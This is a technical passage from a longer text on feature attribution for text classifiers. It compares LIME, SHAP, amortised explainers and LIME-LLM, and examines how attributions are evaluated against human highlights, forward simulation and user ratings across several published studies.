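The choice of unit matters more when prompts for generative models are long. MExGen, which Lucas Monteiro Paes and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with large units and then divides the most important ones. For a Wikipedia article with 117 sentences, a user could score the sentences first and then the roughly 66 words in the top three. This requires about 183 scores, compared with about 2,600 for scoring every word.

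Scoring whole sentences first, and then only the words in the top-ranked sentences, saves model runs but carries errors from the first stage into the second. If only the top three sentences are kept and the third and fourth have nearly equal scores, they may swap places between runs, so that all of a sentence's words, about 20, enter or leave the final ranking together. A sentence may also be dropped in the first stage because its words push the prediction in opposite directions and their effects cancel out.

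SPEX addresses a different source of noise, the joint effects of words that a linear surrogate model can't represent. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and searches for those. In the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 only if two particular words are both present, a linear surrogate leaves residuals of 0.25. A surrogate with a term for the pair fits that model exactly, so any sufficient set of samples gives the same scores. The assumption that few combinations matter is less plausible for a document with hundreds of weak, overlapping influences. The earlier comparison with SHAP measured faithfulness, so it doesn't show how closely repeated runs of SPEX agree.

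### Predicting the scores with a trained model

Yang and colleagues trained a deterministic BERT model to predict SHAP scores. They calculated the scores for the training texts by permutation sampling with 25 orders. They call the model amortised because this initial computation is spread over all later explanations. The model explains a new text in under 50 milliseconds, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

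About 5,000 restaurant reviews were enough to train the amortised model well. Calculating the attribution scores for these reviews takes about 255 hours on one A100 GPU, at 184 seconds per review. The model starts to save time after 5,000 explanations compared with running permutation sampling on every text, and after about 270,000 compared with KernelSHAP with 200 samples, though its rankings are also better than KernelSHAP's.

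The table gives the rank correlation with a fresh run of permutation sampling, which served as a stand-in for the exact Shapley values.

| Method | Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Amortised model | 0.61 | 0.42 |

On reviews, the amortised model did better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples, but on sentence pairs it did clearly worse. In tests that masked the top-ranked tokens, it was more faithful on both datasets than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples.

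How stable the amortised model appears depends partly on which source of randomness is tested. When Yang and colleagues trained the model several times on the same texts with different seeds, the rankings from different copies had a correlation of 0.76 on reviews and 0.77 on sentence pairs. With different random selections of 30% of the training texts, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.57. Users don't see this variation because they have only one copy.

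An error in the amortised model recurs in every explanation of the same text, and probably in similar texts. Yang and colleagues expect the model to miss some important tokens, such as rare ones. If a sentiment classifier relies on the name of an obscure director, the amortised model may never have seen that name in training and may give it a score near zero every time. The amortised model also doesn't run the classifier when explaining a new text, so if someone retrains the classifier, the explanations still describe the old one.

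A partial remedy is to start from the predicted scores and add a few orders of permutation sampling. On reviews, two orders alone had a correlation of 0.52 with the reference scores, and including the prediction raised it to 0.64. With five orders, the gain was smaller, from 0.69 to 0.71. The sampling brings back some random variation, but it also lets the classifier's actual behaviour correct the prediction.

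### Replacing broken texts with fluent ones

More samples can't correct for masked texts that look nothing like the training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma et al., 2026) therefore has a large language model replace the masked words and leaves the other words unchanged. The replacements should preserve the predicted label in half of the samples and change it in the other half. A linear surrogate model then estimates the word scores from only 20 such texts.

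Fluent texts should reduce the part of retraining variation that comes from unfamiliar inputs, but Mihaila and colleagues did not test this. They measured agreement with human highlights on 150 short English texts using ROC-AUC, the probability that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Hate speech (HateXplain) | Ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) |
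|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

The large improvement over LIME is suspect because LIME scored far below chance on two datasets. Reversing its ranking would give 0.664 on hate speech and 0.745 on ungrammatical sentences, both better than LIME-LLM with Claude. A mistake about which label LIME explained could produce this pattern. LIME's software explains the second label by default. In the usual coding of these datasets, that label is "normal" for hate speech and "acceptable" for grammar, and the researchers tested neither class. The same mistake would put LIME near 0.5 on the film review sentences, which were half positive and half negative. The much smaller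 gains over integrated gradients are a better guide.

The language model also adds variation. Ordinary LIME always produces the same text from the same mask, but LIME-LLM might fill the gap in "the waiter was ___" with "slow" in one run and "friendly" in another, and the classifier will respond differently. The score for "rude" then depends partly on the word that replaced it. Mihaila and colleagues report an interval over 30 seeds for LIME but none for LIME-LLM, so the size of this effect is unknown. In the table, the choice of language model alone can change the ROC-AUC by about 0.1.

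The small number of samples is a further concern. By the simplified formula, the standard error with 20 random samples is about 16 times that with 5,000 samples. The formula is only a rough guide here, because LIME-LLM favours masks that cover words it predicts will matter. But if a text has more than 20 words, the regression still has more unknown scores than samples, so its solution depends on the penalty.

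The language model's associations between words and labels may also influence the scores. To change a label from negative to positive, it will replace words that people regard as negative. If the classifier relies on a director's name, the language model is not especially likely to replace that name. Agreement with human highlights could therefore rise even if the attributions became less faithful.

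An explanation took about 23 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash. Longer texts would take more time, since 20 versions of a 1,000-word document require generating 20,000 words. Mihaila and colleagues have not tested long documents or systematically examined other languages. Saving the generated texts makes an explanation reproducible, but measuring how much it depends on those texts requires generating new ones and running the method again.

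### What to report with an attribution

Readers can judge how stable a ranking is only if the report describes how it was produced. The entries below are invented examples for a LIME explanation of a long restaurant review.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Probability of "negative", 0.80, with the name and version of the classifier |
| Units | 140 distinct words, split at spaces and punctuation, one score for all occurrences |
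| Masking rule | Words deleted, no placeholder |
| Samples and settings | 20,000 per run, kernel width 25 |
| Seeds | Ten runs with seeds 1 to 10, scores averaged |
| Overlap between runs | 4.6 of the top five words on average (0.18 expected by chance) |
| Ranks too close to separate | "rude" and "cold" share ranks 1 and 2; no order given below rank 8 |

For languages without spaces between words, the entry on units should name the word segmenter. If the features are tokens, it should name the tokenizer and the rule for combining token scores. Deterministic methods have no seeds, so the report should give the baseline text or the limit on model runs instead. For an amortised model, the report should describe the training texts and their scores. For LIME-LLM, it should name the language model and include the generated texts.

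The calculation for the last row of the table uses the difference between two neighbouring words' scores in each run. With ten runs, the order is reasonably safe if the mean of these differences exceeds 2.26 times their standard deviation divided by √10. The first section assumed that "rude" leads "cold" by 0.02 and that each score has an error of 0.02. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.028 and the required lead is 0.0202, so the assumed lead is slightly too small to order the two words. With 20 runs, the required lead falls to 0.013, and "rude" could be placed first in the report.

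## How attributions are tested against human judgement

Repeated runs show whether a ranking is reproducible, but not whether people find it convincing or learn anything from it. Researchers study this by comparing attributions with human highlights, asking people to predict a model's output after seeing explanations (forward simulation), or asking people to rate the explanations. The results can contradict each other, because people may like an explanation that teaches them nothing about the model.

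### Comparing attributions with human highlights

A human highlight is a passage that a person marks as a reason for the label. What people mark depends on the instruction. For example, suppose the restaurant review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude, but the cake was excellent" is labelled negative. An annotator told to mark the decisive words might choose "cold" and "rude", while one told to mark complete phrases might choose "soup was cold" and "waiter was rude".

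The amount of highlighted text also varies between datasets. In the datasets Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, highlights covered an average of 31% of the text in film reviews and 10% in abstracts of medical trials. The abstracts required expert knowledge, while the film reviews required only the ability to recognise praise and criticism.

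Annotators normally highlight the words that support the correct label, but an attribution explains the label the model predicted. If a model wrongly labels a negative restaurant review positive because of the word "excellent", a faithful attribution ranks that word first and matches none of the highlights. Studies should therefore score attributions separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

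Researchers often convert an attribution's scores into a selection of words before comparing it with human highlights. Jain and colleagues select either the k highest-scoring words anywhere in the text or the k consecutive words with the highest total score. They set k to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text. Using the average selects too many words from a review with one decisive sentence and too few from a review full of complaints.

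The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues published in 2020, collects English texts with human highlights and uses three measures of agreement. Token F1 compares the selected words S with the highlighted words H:

precision = |S ∩ H| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The second measure calculates F1 from whole passages, or spans, instead of words. A selected span counts as a match if its Jaccard index with a human span passes 0.5.

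The third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, needs no cut-off because it uses the precision and recall at every possible k. A common way to calculate the area is average precision, the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the highlighted words.

### The same attribution at two cut-offs

Suppose an attribution method scores each position in the restaurant review separately and gives these scores for "negative": "rude" 0.30, "cold" 0.28, "but" 0.05, "waiter" 0.04, "soup" 0.03, the first "was" 0.02 and the second "was" 0.01. The word "excellent" scores −0.21, and all other words score zero. The table compares the two highest-scoring words and the six highest-scoring words with both sets of highlights.

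| Selection | Token F1, phrases highlighted | Span F1, phrases highlighted | Token F1, only "cold" and "rude" highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 words | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Top 6 words | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With two words selected, precision is perfect against the highlighted phrases, but recall is two out of six. Span F1 is zero because "cold" and "rude" each cover a third of a phrase. With six words selected, token F1 rises to 0.83 against the phrases and falls to 0.50 against the single words. The better cut-off depends on whether the annotators had to mark phrases or single words.

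Other choices change the result too. Ranking words by absolute score brings "excellent" into the top six and lowers token F1 against the phrases to 0.67. The best passage of six consecutive words, "cold and the waiter was rude", also scores 0.67. Average precision needs no cut-off, but it still depends on the highlights. It is 0.87 when the highlights are the phrases and 1.00 when they are the two single words.

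### What a good or bad score means

An agreement score needs two reference points, one for chance and one for people. A method that selects words at random has an expected precision equal to the share of the text that the annotators highlighted, which is about 0.31 for the film reviews and 0.10 for the medical abstracts. A precision of 0.30 is therefore no better than chance on the reviews but three times chance on the abstracts. For long texts, the area under the precision-recall curve has nearly the same chance level.

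The upper reference point is the agreement between annotators. In the example, the two annotators' highlights have a token F1 of 0.50, so an attribution that exactly matched one annotator's highlights would score only 0.50 against the other's. If a study reports an F1 of 0.45 but not the agreement between annotators, readers can't tell whether the attribution is poor or almost as good as a second annotator.

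The model can also cause a low score. For the classifier described earlier, which relies on a director's name, a perfectly faithful attribution method would get an F1 close to zero because annotators highlight words such as "superb" instead. An unfaithful method that always highlights emotional words would score much higher on the same model.

Agreement with human highlights can't show which attribution method is most faithful. When agreement is low, deleting the top-ranked words helps to explain why. Suppose an attribution ranks the director's name highest in a film review, but people highlighted "superb". If deleting the name changes the prediction and deleting "superb" does not, the attribution is probably right and the model is using a poor reason.

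### Deciding from the highlighted words alone

People can also test a selection by trying to classify a text from it. Jain and colleagues did this with their method FRESH, which selects excerpts using one model's attribution scores and then trains a second classifier on the excerpts alone. Each excerpt therefore contains everything the second classifier used, but it doesn't show how the classifier used it.

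Three crowd workers read each excerpt from 100 film reviews and 100 passages and chose a label. Each passage came with a question and a proposed answer. The table gives the accuracy of the workers' majority vote.

| Source of the excerpt | Film reviews | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, consecutive words | 92% | 69% |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 65% |
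| Random, consecutive words | 84% | 65% |
| Random, separate words | 65% | 58% |

Accuracy was 92%, compared with 84% for a random excerpt of about a third of a film review. With 100 texts, that difference is less than two standard errors. For questions about a passage, the advantage over a random excerpt was only four points. Film reviews are redundant, so without the random excerpts for comparison, a reader could easily credit the method with accuracy that comes from the redundancy.

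The crowd workers also rated how easy the excerpts were to read, from 1 to 5. On film reviews, consecutive words from FRESH scored 3.88 and separate words scored 3.63. On the questions, the scores were 3.68 and 2.50. Even if a ranking of scattered words identifies the right evidence, it may therefore do worse with readers simply because they can't follow the text.

### Forward simulation and its control group

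In forward simulation, people try to predict a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They first see some texts with the model's predictions, then predict its output on new texts. After studying explanations for the first texts, they predict the outputs for the new texts again. The new texts must appear without explanations, because words coloured as evidence for "negative" would reveal the answer.

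Participants may improve because they have had more practice, so a control group should go through the same steps without seeing explanations. The effect of the explanations is

(change in accuracy with explanations) − (change in accuracy without explanations)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78% with explanations and from 70% to 76% in the control group, the explanations account for only two of the eight percentage points.

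The test also needs texts that the model gets wrong. If a model is right 99% of the time, a participant who knows the correct answers can predict nearly all its outputs without understanding how it works.

### Explaining detectors of machine-generated text

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) combined forward simulation with automated tests of stability. Detecting machine-generated text is a harder task to judge than sentiment, because most people don't know which words distinguish a text by ChatGPT from one by a person.

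The study used three detectors and 305 English answers of 50 to 150 words, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Two of the detectors were versions of RoBERTa, with accuracies of 99% and 92% on these texts. The third, DetectGPT, compares a text with randomly altered versions of it and was 74% accurate.

The explanations came from LIME, SHAP's Partition explainer and Anchor. Anchor, by the inventors of LIME, produces a rule instead of scores. The rule is a set of words whose presence keeps the prediction the same in at least a chosen share of altered texts, here 75%. For the stability tests, the researchers gave words in the rule a score of one and all others zero.

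The table gives averages over the three detectors. The last row is the mean of three ratings from 1 to 5.

| Test | LIME | SHAP | Anchor | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| Continuity | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Contrastivity, old and new ending | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Contrastivity, beginning and new ending | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
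| Users' accuracy before explanations | 74.1% | 75.5% | 69.4% | – |
| Users' accuracy after explanations | 64.4% | 77.8% | 69.9% | – |
| Perceived usefulness | 3.43 | 2.92 | 2.52 | – |

**Consistency** measures how similar an explainer's attributions are when it is rerun on the same text. The researchers explained each text five times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The Partition explainer has no random step, so it scored 1 for the two RoBERTa detectors. Its average across the three detectors was 0.70, which implies a score of only about 0.09 for DetectGPT. Even a deterministic explainer gives unstable attributions when the model's own output varies between runs, as DetectGPT's does.

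LIME's low score is partly due to its small number of samples. It used 1,000 for the RoBERTa detectors and 500 for DetectGPT, instead of the default 5,000, so that it would take about as long as SHAP. The comparison is fair for similar running times, but it understates how stable LIME can be.

Continuity measures how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. The researchers replaced one random token in each text with words from a language model, five times, and kept only versions with the same predicted label. They compared the explanations of the unchanged parts. SHAP scored above 0.8 for both RoBERTa detectors but only 0.08 for DetectGPT, where LIME scored 0.27.

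LIME and Anchor scored higher for continuity than for consistency. This is odd, because explanations should not agree more when the text is reworded than when the method is rerun on the same text. The two tests probably differ in some detail of the random seeds or the calculation, so comparing methods within one row of the table is safer than comparing the two rows.

**Contrastivity** tests whether explanations differ when predictions do. The researchers cut words from the end of a text and had a language model write a new ending, until the detector changed its label. They discarded texts in which this replaced more than half of the words. The new ending should score higher for the new label than the old ending did, and higher than the unchanged beginning. The table gives the share of texts that met each expectation, so random scores would get about 0.5.

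Comparing the old ending with the new one is fairer than comparing the beginning with the new ending. Suppose the beginning of a text already looked machine-written, but a very human ending outweighed it. Replacing that ending with neutral words changes the label to "machine". A faithful attribution would then score the beginning highest and fail the second comparison.

Two further tests measured faithfulness. In the first, the researchers mixed human-written and ChatGPT-written sentences and checked whether the top-ranked word came from a sentence of the predicted kind. SHAP succeeded in 69% of cases, Anchor in 59%, random scores in 57% and LIME in 55%. In the second, they masked the ten top-ranked words in texts that the detectors had classified correctly. Accuracy changed by 50% with SHAP, 47% with LIME and 51% with random words. Masking seems to affect the detectors' predictions so strongly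 that this test can't distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

### What users learned and what they thought they learned

For the forward simulation, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 36 students with a background in computer science. Each saw one explanation method for one detector. They studied 18 texts with the detector's decisions and predicted its decisions on 18 others. They then saw explanations for the first 18 and repeated their predictions for the second 18. Each text in the first set was paired with one in the second that had a similar explanation, so participants could apply what they had learned.

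Accuracy in the LIME group fell from 74.1% to 64.4%, a relative drop of 13%. These figures are consistent with 12 participants per method giving 18 answers each, in which case correct answers fell from 160 to 139 out of 216. The small gains with SHAP and Anchor were not significant.

Yet participants rated LIME as the most useful. On average, they agreed that its explanations helped them understand individual decisions, helped them understand how the detector worked, and would help them predict the detector's behaviour. For SHAP, they agreed slightly that the explanations helped them understand individual decisions, but disagreed with the other two statements. For Anchor, they disagreed with all three.

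Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may explain the contrast, since LIME showed ten words and SHAP scored every word. A short list is easy to read and turn into a rule. LIME's instability may also have contributed, because if a second run would have shown different words, participants who remembered the words from the first run were partly learning noise. The study did not test either explanation.

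Accuracy in the LIME group fell for all three detectors, which is fairly strong evidence that LIME's explanations didn't help. But the reported p-value of 0.006 is too small, because the test treats 216 answers from about 12 people as independent. The study also had no control group, and some participants may have become tired or careless on the second attempt. This should have affected all the methods, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the change within any one group.

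The result also shows that a method can score well on automated tests without producing useful explanations. SHAP did best in the stability tests, but users gained only about two percentage points. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against giving such explanations to untrained users, but recommend SHAP for people who examine models or datasets.

### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Ratings are quicker to collect than participants' predictions, but people may rate an explanation highly because it sounds sensible. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) showed 42 online participants four types of explanation for a classifier's predictions on film reviews, none of which used SHAP. LIME and Anchor explained the individual prediction, though the study describes Anchor's rules as applying to a group of similar texts. The other two came from simple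 models that imitated the classifier on the whole dataset: a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight, and a decision tree, which gives rules.

Participants knew the label and rated all four explanations of the same review from 1 to 5. For another review, they chose the explanation they trusted most.

| Explanation | Satisfaction | Chosen as most trustworthy (39 valid answers) |
|---|---|---|
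| Logistic regression | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchor | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

Participants clearly preferred logistic regression in the trust question. The satisfaction scores are much closer together, all near or below the midpoint, and the study does not report how much they varied between participants.

Participants' reasons were mostly about meaning. Even some who preferred the decision tree wrote that its words were related to films or that it sounded like a review. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that explanations of the whole model contain more words that make sense to people. Participants could not check whether the classifier used those words, so their trust reflected how plausible the explanations seemed.

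The trust was justified here, because the classifier was itself a linear model based on word counts and the logistic regression matched its predictions 99% of the time. A fixed list of sensible words could look just as trustworthy for a BERT-type model but describe it badly, because such a model's use of a word depends on the surrounding words.

Cesarini and colleagues also measured usefulness by asking participants to label reviews with and without explanations and recording how long they took. Anchor scored best on this measure, although it had one of the lowest satisfaction scores. Rules generally shortened response times more than lists of words did. But a quick answer can be wrong, and the task was to judge the review, so response time doesn't show whether participants understood the classifier.

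LIME was the favourite in the detector study but had the lowest satisfaction score in the film review study. These results don't necessarily conflict, because participants in the detector study saw only one method, while those in the film review study saw LIME next to explanations made of more familiar words. A satisfaction score depends on the alternatives and the task, so it isn't a fixed property of a method.

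### How the display changes what people read

People can misread even a correct attribution. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked crowd workers how important words in highlighted English and German texts had been to a model. The colours already showed each word's importance, but the workers' answers also depended on irrelevant features such as word length.

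One likely reason is that a long word has a larger coloured area than a short one with the same score. The same scores may therefore leave different impressions in English than in languages with many long words, such as German and Turkish. Some plots of right-to-left scripts are a more extreme case, because people can't read the labels at all.

Schuff and colleagues tried adjusting the colours to offset the predicted misreading and, separately, replacing the coloured text with bar charts. Both remedies reduced some of the distortions. But when a bar chart replaces a long text, readers no longer see the words in context.

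Forward simulation and ratings therefore test the attribution together with its display. The detector study used each method's usual display, so it can't show how SHAP's scores would have done in LIME's format. Giving both methods the same format and the same number of words would separate the effect of the attribution from that of the display.

### Combining human agreement with other measures

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, combine four measures into one score for each attribution method. They tested six methods on film reviews and tweets with five models. Human agreement (HA) compares each method's ranking with the words that three machine-learning experts ranked as important in 100 texts per dataset. Robustness (R) is the average change in word scores after a change to the text, so lower is better.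 Consistency (Cn) relates differences in explanations between retrained models to differences in attention. Contrastivity (Ct) measures how much the scores differ between classes. The combined score is

(HA + (1 − R) + Cn + Ct) / 4

The table shows results for DeBERTa, the largest model, on film reviews. The last two columns give the score calculated from the formula and the score Mersha and colleagues report.

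| Method | HA | 1 − R | Cn | Ct | Score from formula | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Input times gradient | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
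| Grad-CAM (a gradient method) | 0.65 | 0.96 | −0.97 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Several printed scores don't follow from the formula. Grad-CAM's score should be the lowest in the table because its consistency is strongly negative. SHAP's printed scores for tweets and film reviews are identical for four of the five models, although the separate measures differ. LIME comes first here with both the printed scores and the scores calculated from the formula.

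LIME's lead also doesn't depend much on the equal weights. It beats SHAP on all four measures in the table, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. With the other three measures weighted equally, layer-wise relevance propagation would overtake LIME only if contrastivity made up more than about 60% of the total weight.

The combined score averages four measures, so high scores on two questionable ones can make up for failure on the others. Attention weights score 0.52 overall despite doing very badly on two measures, because the other two, robustness and consistency, favour them for the reasons given in the first section. None of the four measures tests faithfulness.

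The measure of agreement with human annotators is also doubtful. Mersha and colleagues call it average precision, but in their worked example a word counts only if the method and the annotators give it the same rank. The example compares two lists of the same five words, with only the last two swapped, and the score is 0.6. The usual average precision would be 1.

Under this strict rule, LIME's agreement of 0.97 is hard to believe. If the lists had five words, as in the example, LIME must have matched the annotators' words and their order exactly for at least 85 of the 100 film reviews. In the experiments by Burger and colleagues, a second run of LIME on film reviews kept only 83% of its own top five words, even with order ignored. The models were different, but LIME would have to match the annotators' lists more closely than its repeated runs usually match each other. The actual scoring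 may have been more lenient than the example.

The study doesn't report how closely the experts agreed with each other, which would have provided a check. The results for text length are also puzzling, because for all five models LIME agreed more with people on film reviews than on tweets, while SHAP agreed less. The study discussed in the first section offers no independent support, because Mersha and colleagues report the same scores there for LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention weights.

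The detector study found the opposite ranking for stability, with SHAP well ahead of LIME. It used a deterministic version of SHAP, different models and a measure of agreement that doesn't favour small scores. Each ranking could be right for its own setting, and a combined score hides the choices behind it. Someone choosing a method for long film reviews would learn more from four separate results: agreement with annotators' highlights (alongside the annotators' agreement with each other), overlap between reruns, an erasure test, and the change in users' predictions compared with a control group.

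## Agreement with human highlights in long and non-English texts

Most datasets with human highlights contain short English texts. For longer texts or other languages, researchers must ask people to highlight new texts or transfer highlights from an English version. Agreement scores depend heavily on how they do this and on how much of each text the highlights cover.

### Lawyers' highlights on Swiss court cases

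*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) tested occlusion on Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions. Its classifiers use the facts section of a case to predict whether the court approved or dismissed the request. Two law students and a lawyer marked 108 cases, 36 each in German, French and Italian. The court had approved the request in half of them.

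The three experts marked sentences or parts of sentences that supported or opposed the judgement. They read the whole case, including the court's reasoning, while the classifiers received only the facts. The extra text helped the experts agree, but some of their marks may depend on it.

All three experts are native German speakers, one is also a native Italian speaker, and none is a native French speaker. Santosh and colleagues measured agreement between the experts only for the German cases, so there is no human agreement to compare the French and Italian scores with. In the first round on the German cases, the Jaccard index between two experts' marks was 0.64 to 0.82, but this includes the names of lower courts, which are easy to find. Agreement was lower for opposing passages. The experts then settled their differences in discussion.

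The classifiers are BERT-type models that process up to 2,048 tokens in four blocks. For 74 of the cases, the researchers removed one to four passages with the same mark and recorded the change in the model's confidence. They labelled the passages "supporting" if the confidence fell and "opposing" if it rose. The table gives F1 scores for supporting passages on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two rows are calculated from the number of test items with each mark.

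| | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test items that experts marked as supporting | 10% | 39% | 2% |
| F1 of the six models | 15–27 | 40–49 | 11–20 |
| F1 if every item gets a random sign | 17 | 44 | 4 |
| F1 if only neutral items get a random sign | 31 | 72 | 8 |

The F1 scores can't show in which language the models agree best with lawyers, because random signs score higher in some languages than in others. French has the highest scores, but random signs would score 44 there because so many of the items are supporting. Labelling every French item "supporting" would score 56, more than any of the models. Italian has the lowest scores but is the only language in which all six models clearly beat random signs.

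The share of supporting items also depends on how the researchers built the test. The item counts are consistent with the researchers removing every combination of up to four passages with the same mark. If so, a case with four supporting passages gives one item with four passages missing, while a case with 15 gives 1,365. In French, 1,477 of the 2,467 supporting items have four passages missing. If the 85 supporting passages were spread evenly over the 24 French cases, there would be only 13 such items. One or two cases with many supporting passages therefore probably dominate the French score.

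### Almost no room for "neutral"

Neutral passages make up 60% of the French items, 89% of the German and 97% of the Italian. The test counts a passage as neutral only if removing it leaves the model's confidence exactly the same, which rarely happens. F1 for neutral passages was between 4 and 19, and even the best German model can have labelled at most about 11% of the neutral items correctly.

This also lowers the scores for supporting passages, because many neutral passages are labelled as supporting. As the last row of the table shows, a method that identified every supporting and opposing passage but gave neutral ones random signs would score only 31 in German and 8 in Italian. The Italian models scored higher than 8 because removing neutral passages raised their confidence more often than it lowered it. A fairer rule would, for example, treat changes below one percentage point as neutral.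 Santosh and colleagues themselves call for a measure that uses the size of the change.

Wrong predictions lower the scores further, because the experts marked passages that support the court's decision rather than the model's prediction. For opposing passages, F1 was below 4 in every language, about what random signs would give.

### Better predictions without better agreement

The six models differ in whether they were pretrained on one language or many, whether they learned from Swiss cases in one language or all three, and whether the training data included machine-translated cases. In French, the monolingual model predicted best but agreed least with the experts. In German, a model trained jointly on the three languages agreed most, although four of the other five predicted better. Across the six models, the correlation between prediction performance and agreement with the experts is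 0.03 in German, −0.04 in French and 0.78 in Italian. Six models are too few to establish a relationship even in Italian, and there is no sign in German or French that models that predict better also agree more with the experts.

A model with higher agreement could also be more sensitive to irrelevant information. Santosh and colleagues replaced the name of the lower court in each case, about seven words in a 350-word text. In Italian, this changed the jointly trained model's prediction from approval to dismissal in 4.9% of tests and from dismissal to approval in 4.2%, compared with 0.1% and 1.2% for the monolingual model. Yet the jointly trained model had the higher F1 for supporting passages, 19 compared with 11.

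### Variation among readers and among models

The Swiss experts' discussions produced one set of marks per case, so the data don't show how differently people read a text. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) kept every reader's marks and compared variation among readers with variation among retrained models. The task was to separate news from opinion in French-language Belgian press articles, as in the group's earlier work on training randomness.

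Twenty-six journalism students classified 60 excerpts and highlighted the words behind their choice in three colours, from slightly to very important. All 26 agreed on the class of only 16 excerpts. The researchers picked ten of these at random, five from each class, and had 16 more people mark them. All 42 readers were native French speakers. The excerpts are the openings of articles and are only 69 to 129 tokens long, so they don't represent long texts.

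The researchers also trained 100 copies of CamemBERT with different seeds and explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation. For each group, they calculated the mean correlation with the mean explanation (MCWME), as Loncour and colleagues had done.

The models agreed with each other more than the readers did when all words counted, but less when only the most important word counted. Agreement fell in both groups on the second measure, but much further among the models. One likely reason is that readers marked a few long passages, while the models' scores were scattered over many single words. A user who sees only the top word of an attribution would therefore see more variation between models than between people.

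Agreement also depended on whether the text was news or opinion. Once enough words were included, the models' score levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. These scores correspond to correlations between two individual models of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for news and 0.2 to 0.3 for opinion. Readers, by contrast, agreed slightly more on opinion. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that opinion articles contain clear signs of subjectivity that people easily notice.

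All 42 readers identified one opinion excerpt as opinion, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news. Those 57 models gave high scores to words from a quotation. The other 43 gave high scores to the French word for "reason" in the expression "to be right to", which readers also marked most strongly. The two groups of models shared almost no top-scoring words, as expected when attributions reflect different predictions.

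The readers and models often relied on different words even when they agreed on the class. In one news text, readers mostly marked sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb introducing a quotation. In an opinion text, readers marked verbs such as those for "mock" and "retaliate", while the models gave more weight to connecting words such as "however" and "because". These comparisons come from inspecting a few texts, and the study does not score the overlap between readers and models.

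Bogaert and colleagues' most practical claim is that sorting the models' scores into four levels, like the colours available to readers, increases their similarity with human explanations. Their figures show that the level of agreement among models became closer to the level among readers, but this doesn't establish that models and readers highlight the same words. If all readers marked only verbs and all models marked only quotation marks, agreement within each group would be perfect, yet their highlights would not overlap. Bogaert and colleagues also caution that grouping scores creates ties, which can raise a correlation without any real improvement.

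The choice of texts favours agreement among readers, because the ten excerpts come from the 16 whose class was obvious to every student. In the other 44, readers who disagreed about the class would probably have marked different words too.

### English highlights in fifteen languages

Asking 42 people to mark ten short excerpts is slow, and repeating this in many languages would be expensive. Zaman and Belinkov built e-XNLI, a dataset with highlights in 15 languages, without collecting new marks. It contains sentence pairs for the same inference task as MNLI. The highlights came from the following steps:

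1. For each English pair, the researchers ran mBERT and scored every word by its saliency, the size of the gradient at that word.
2. They highlighted all words with a score above 0.167. This threshold had best reproduced the human highlights in e-SNLI, a similar English dataset.
3. They used a program called awesome-align to find the matching words in each translation and highlighted those too.

An attribution method produced the original English highlights in e-XNLI, and people chose only the method and the threshold. Using e-XNLI as a standard for human reasons would therefore favour saliency and similar methods.

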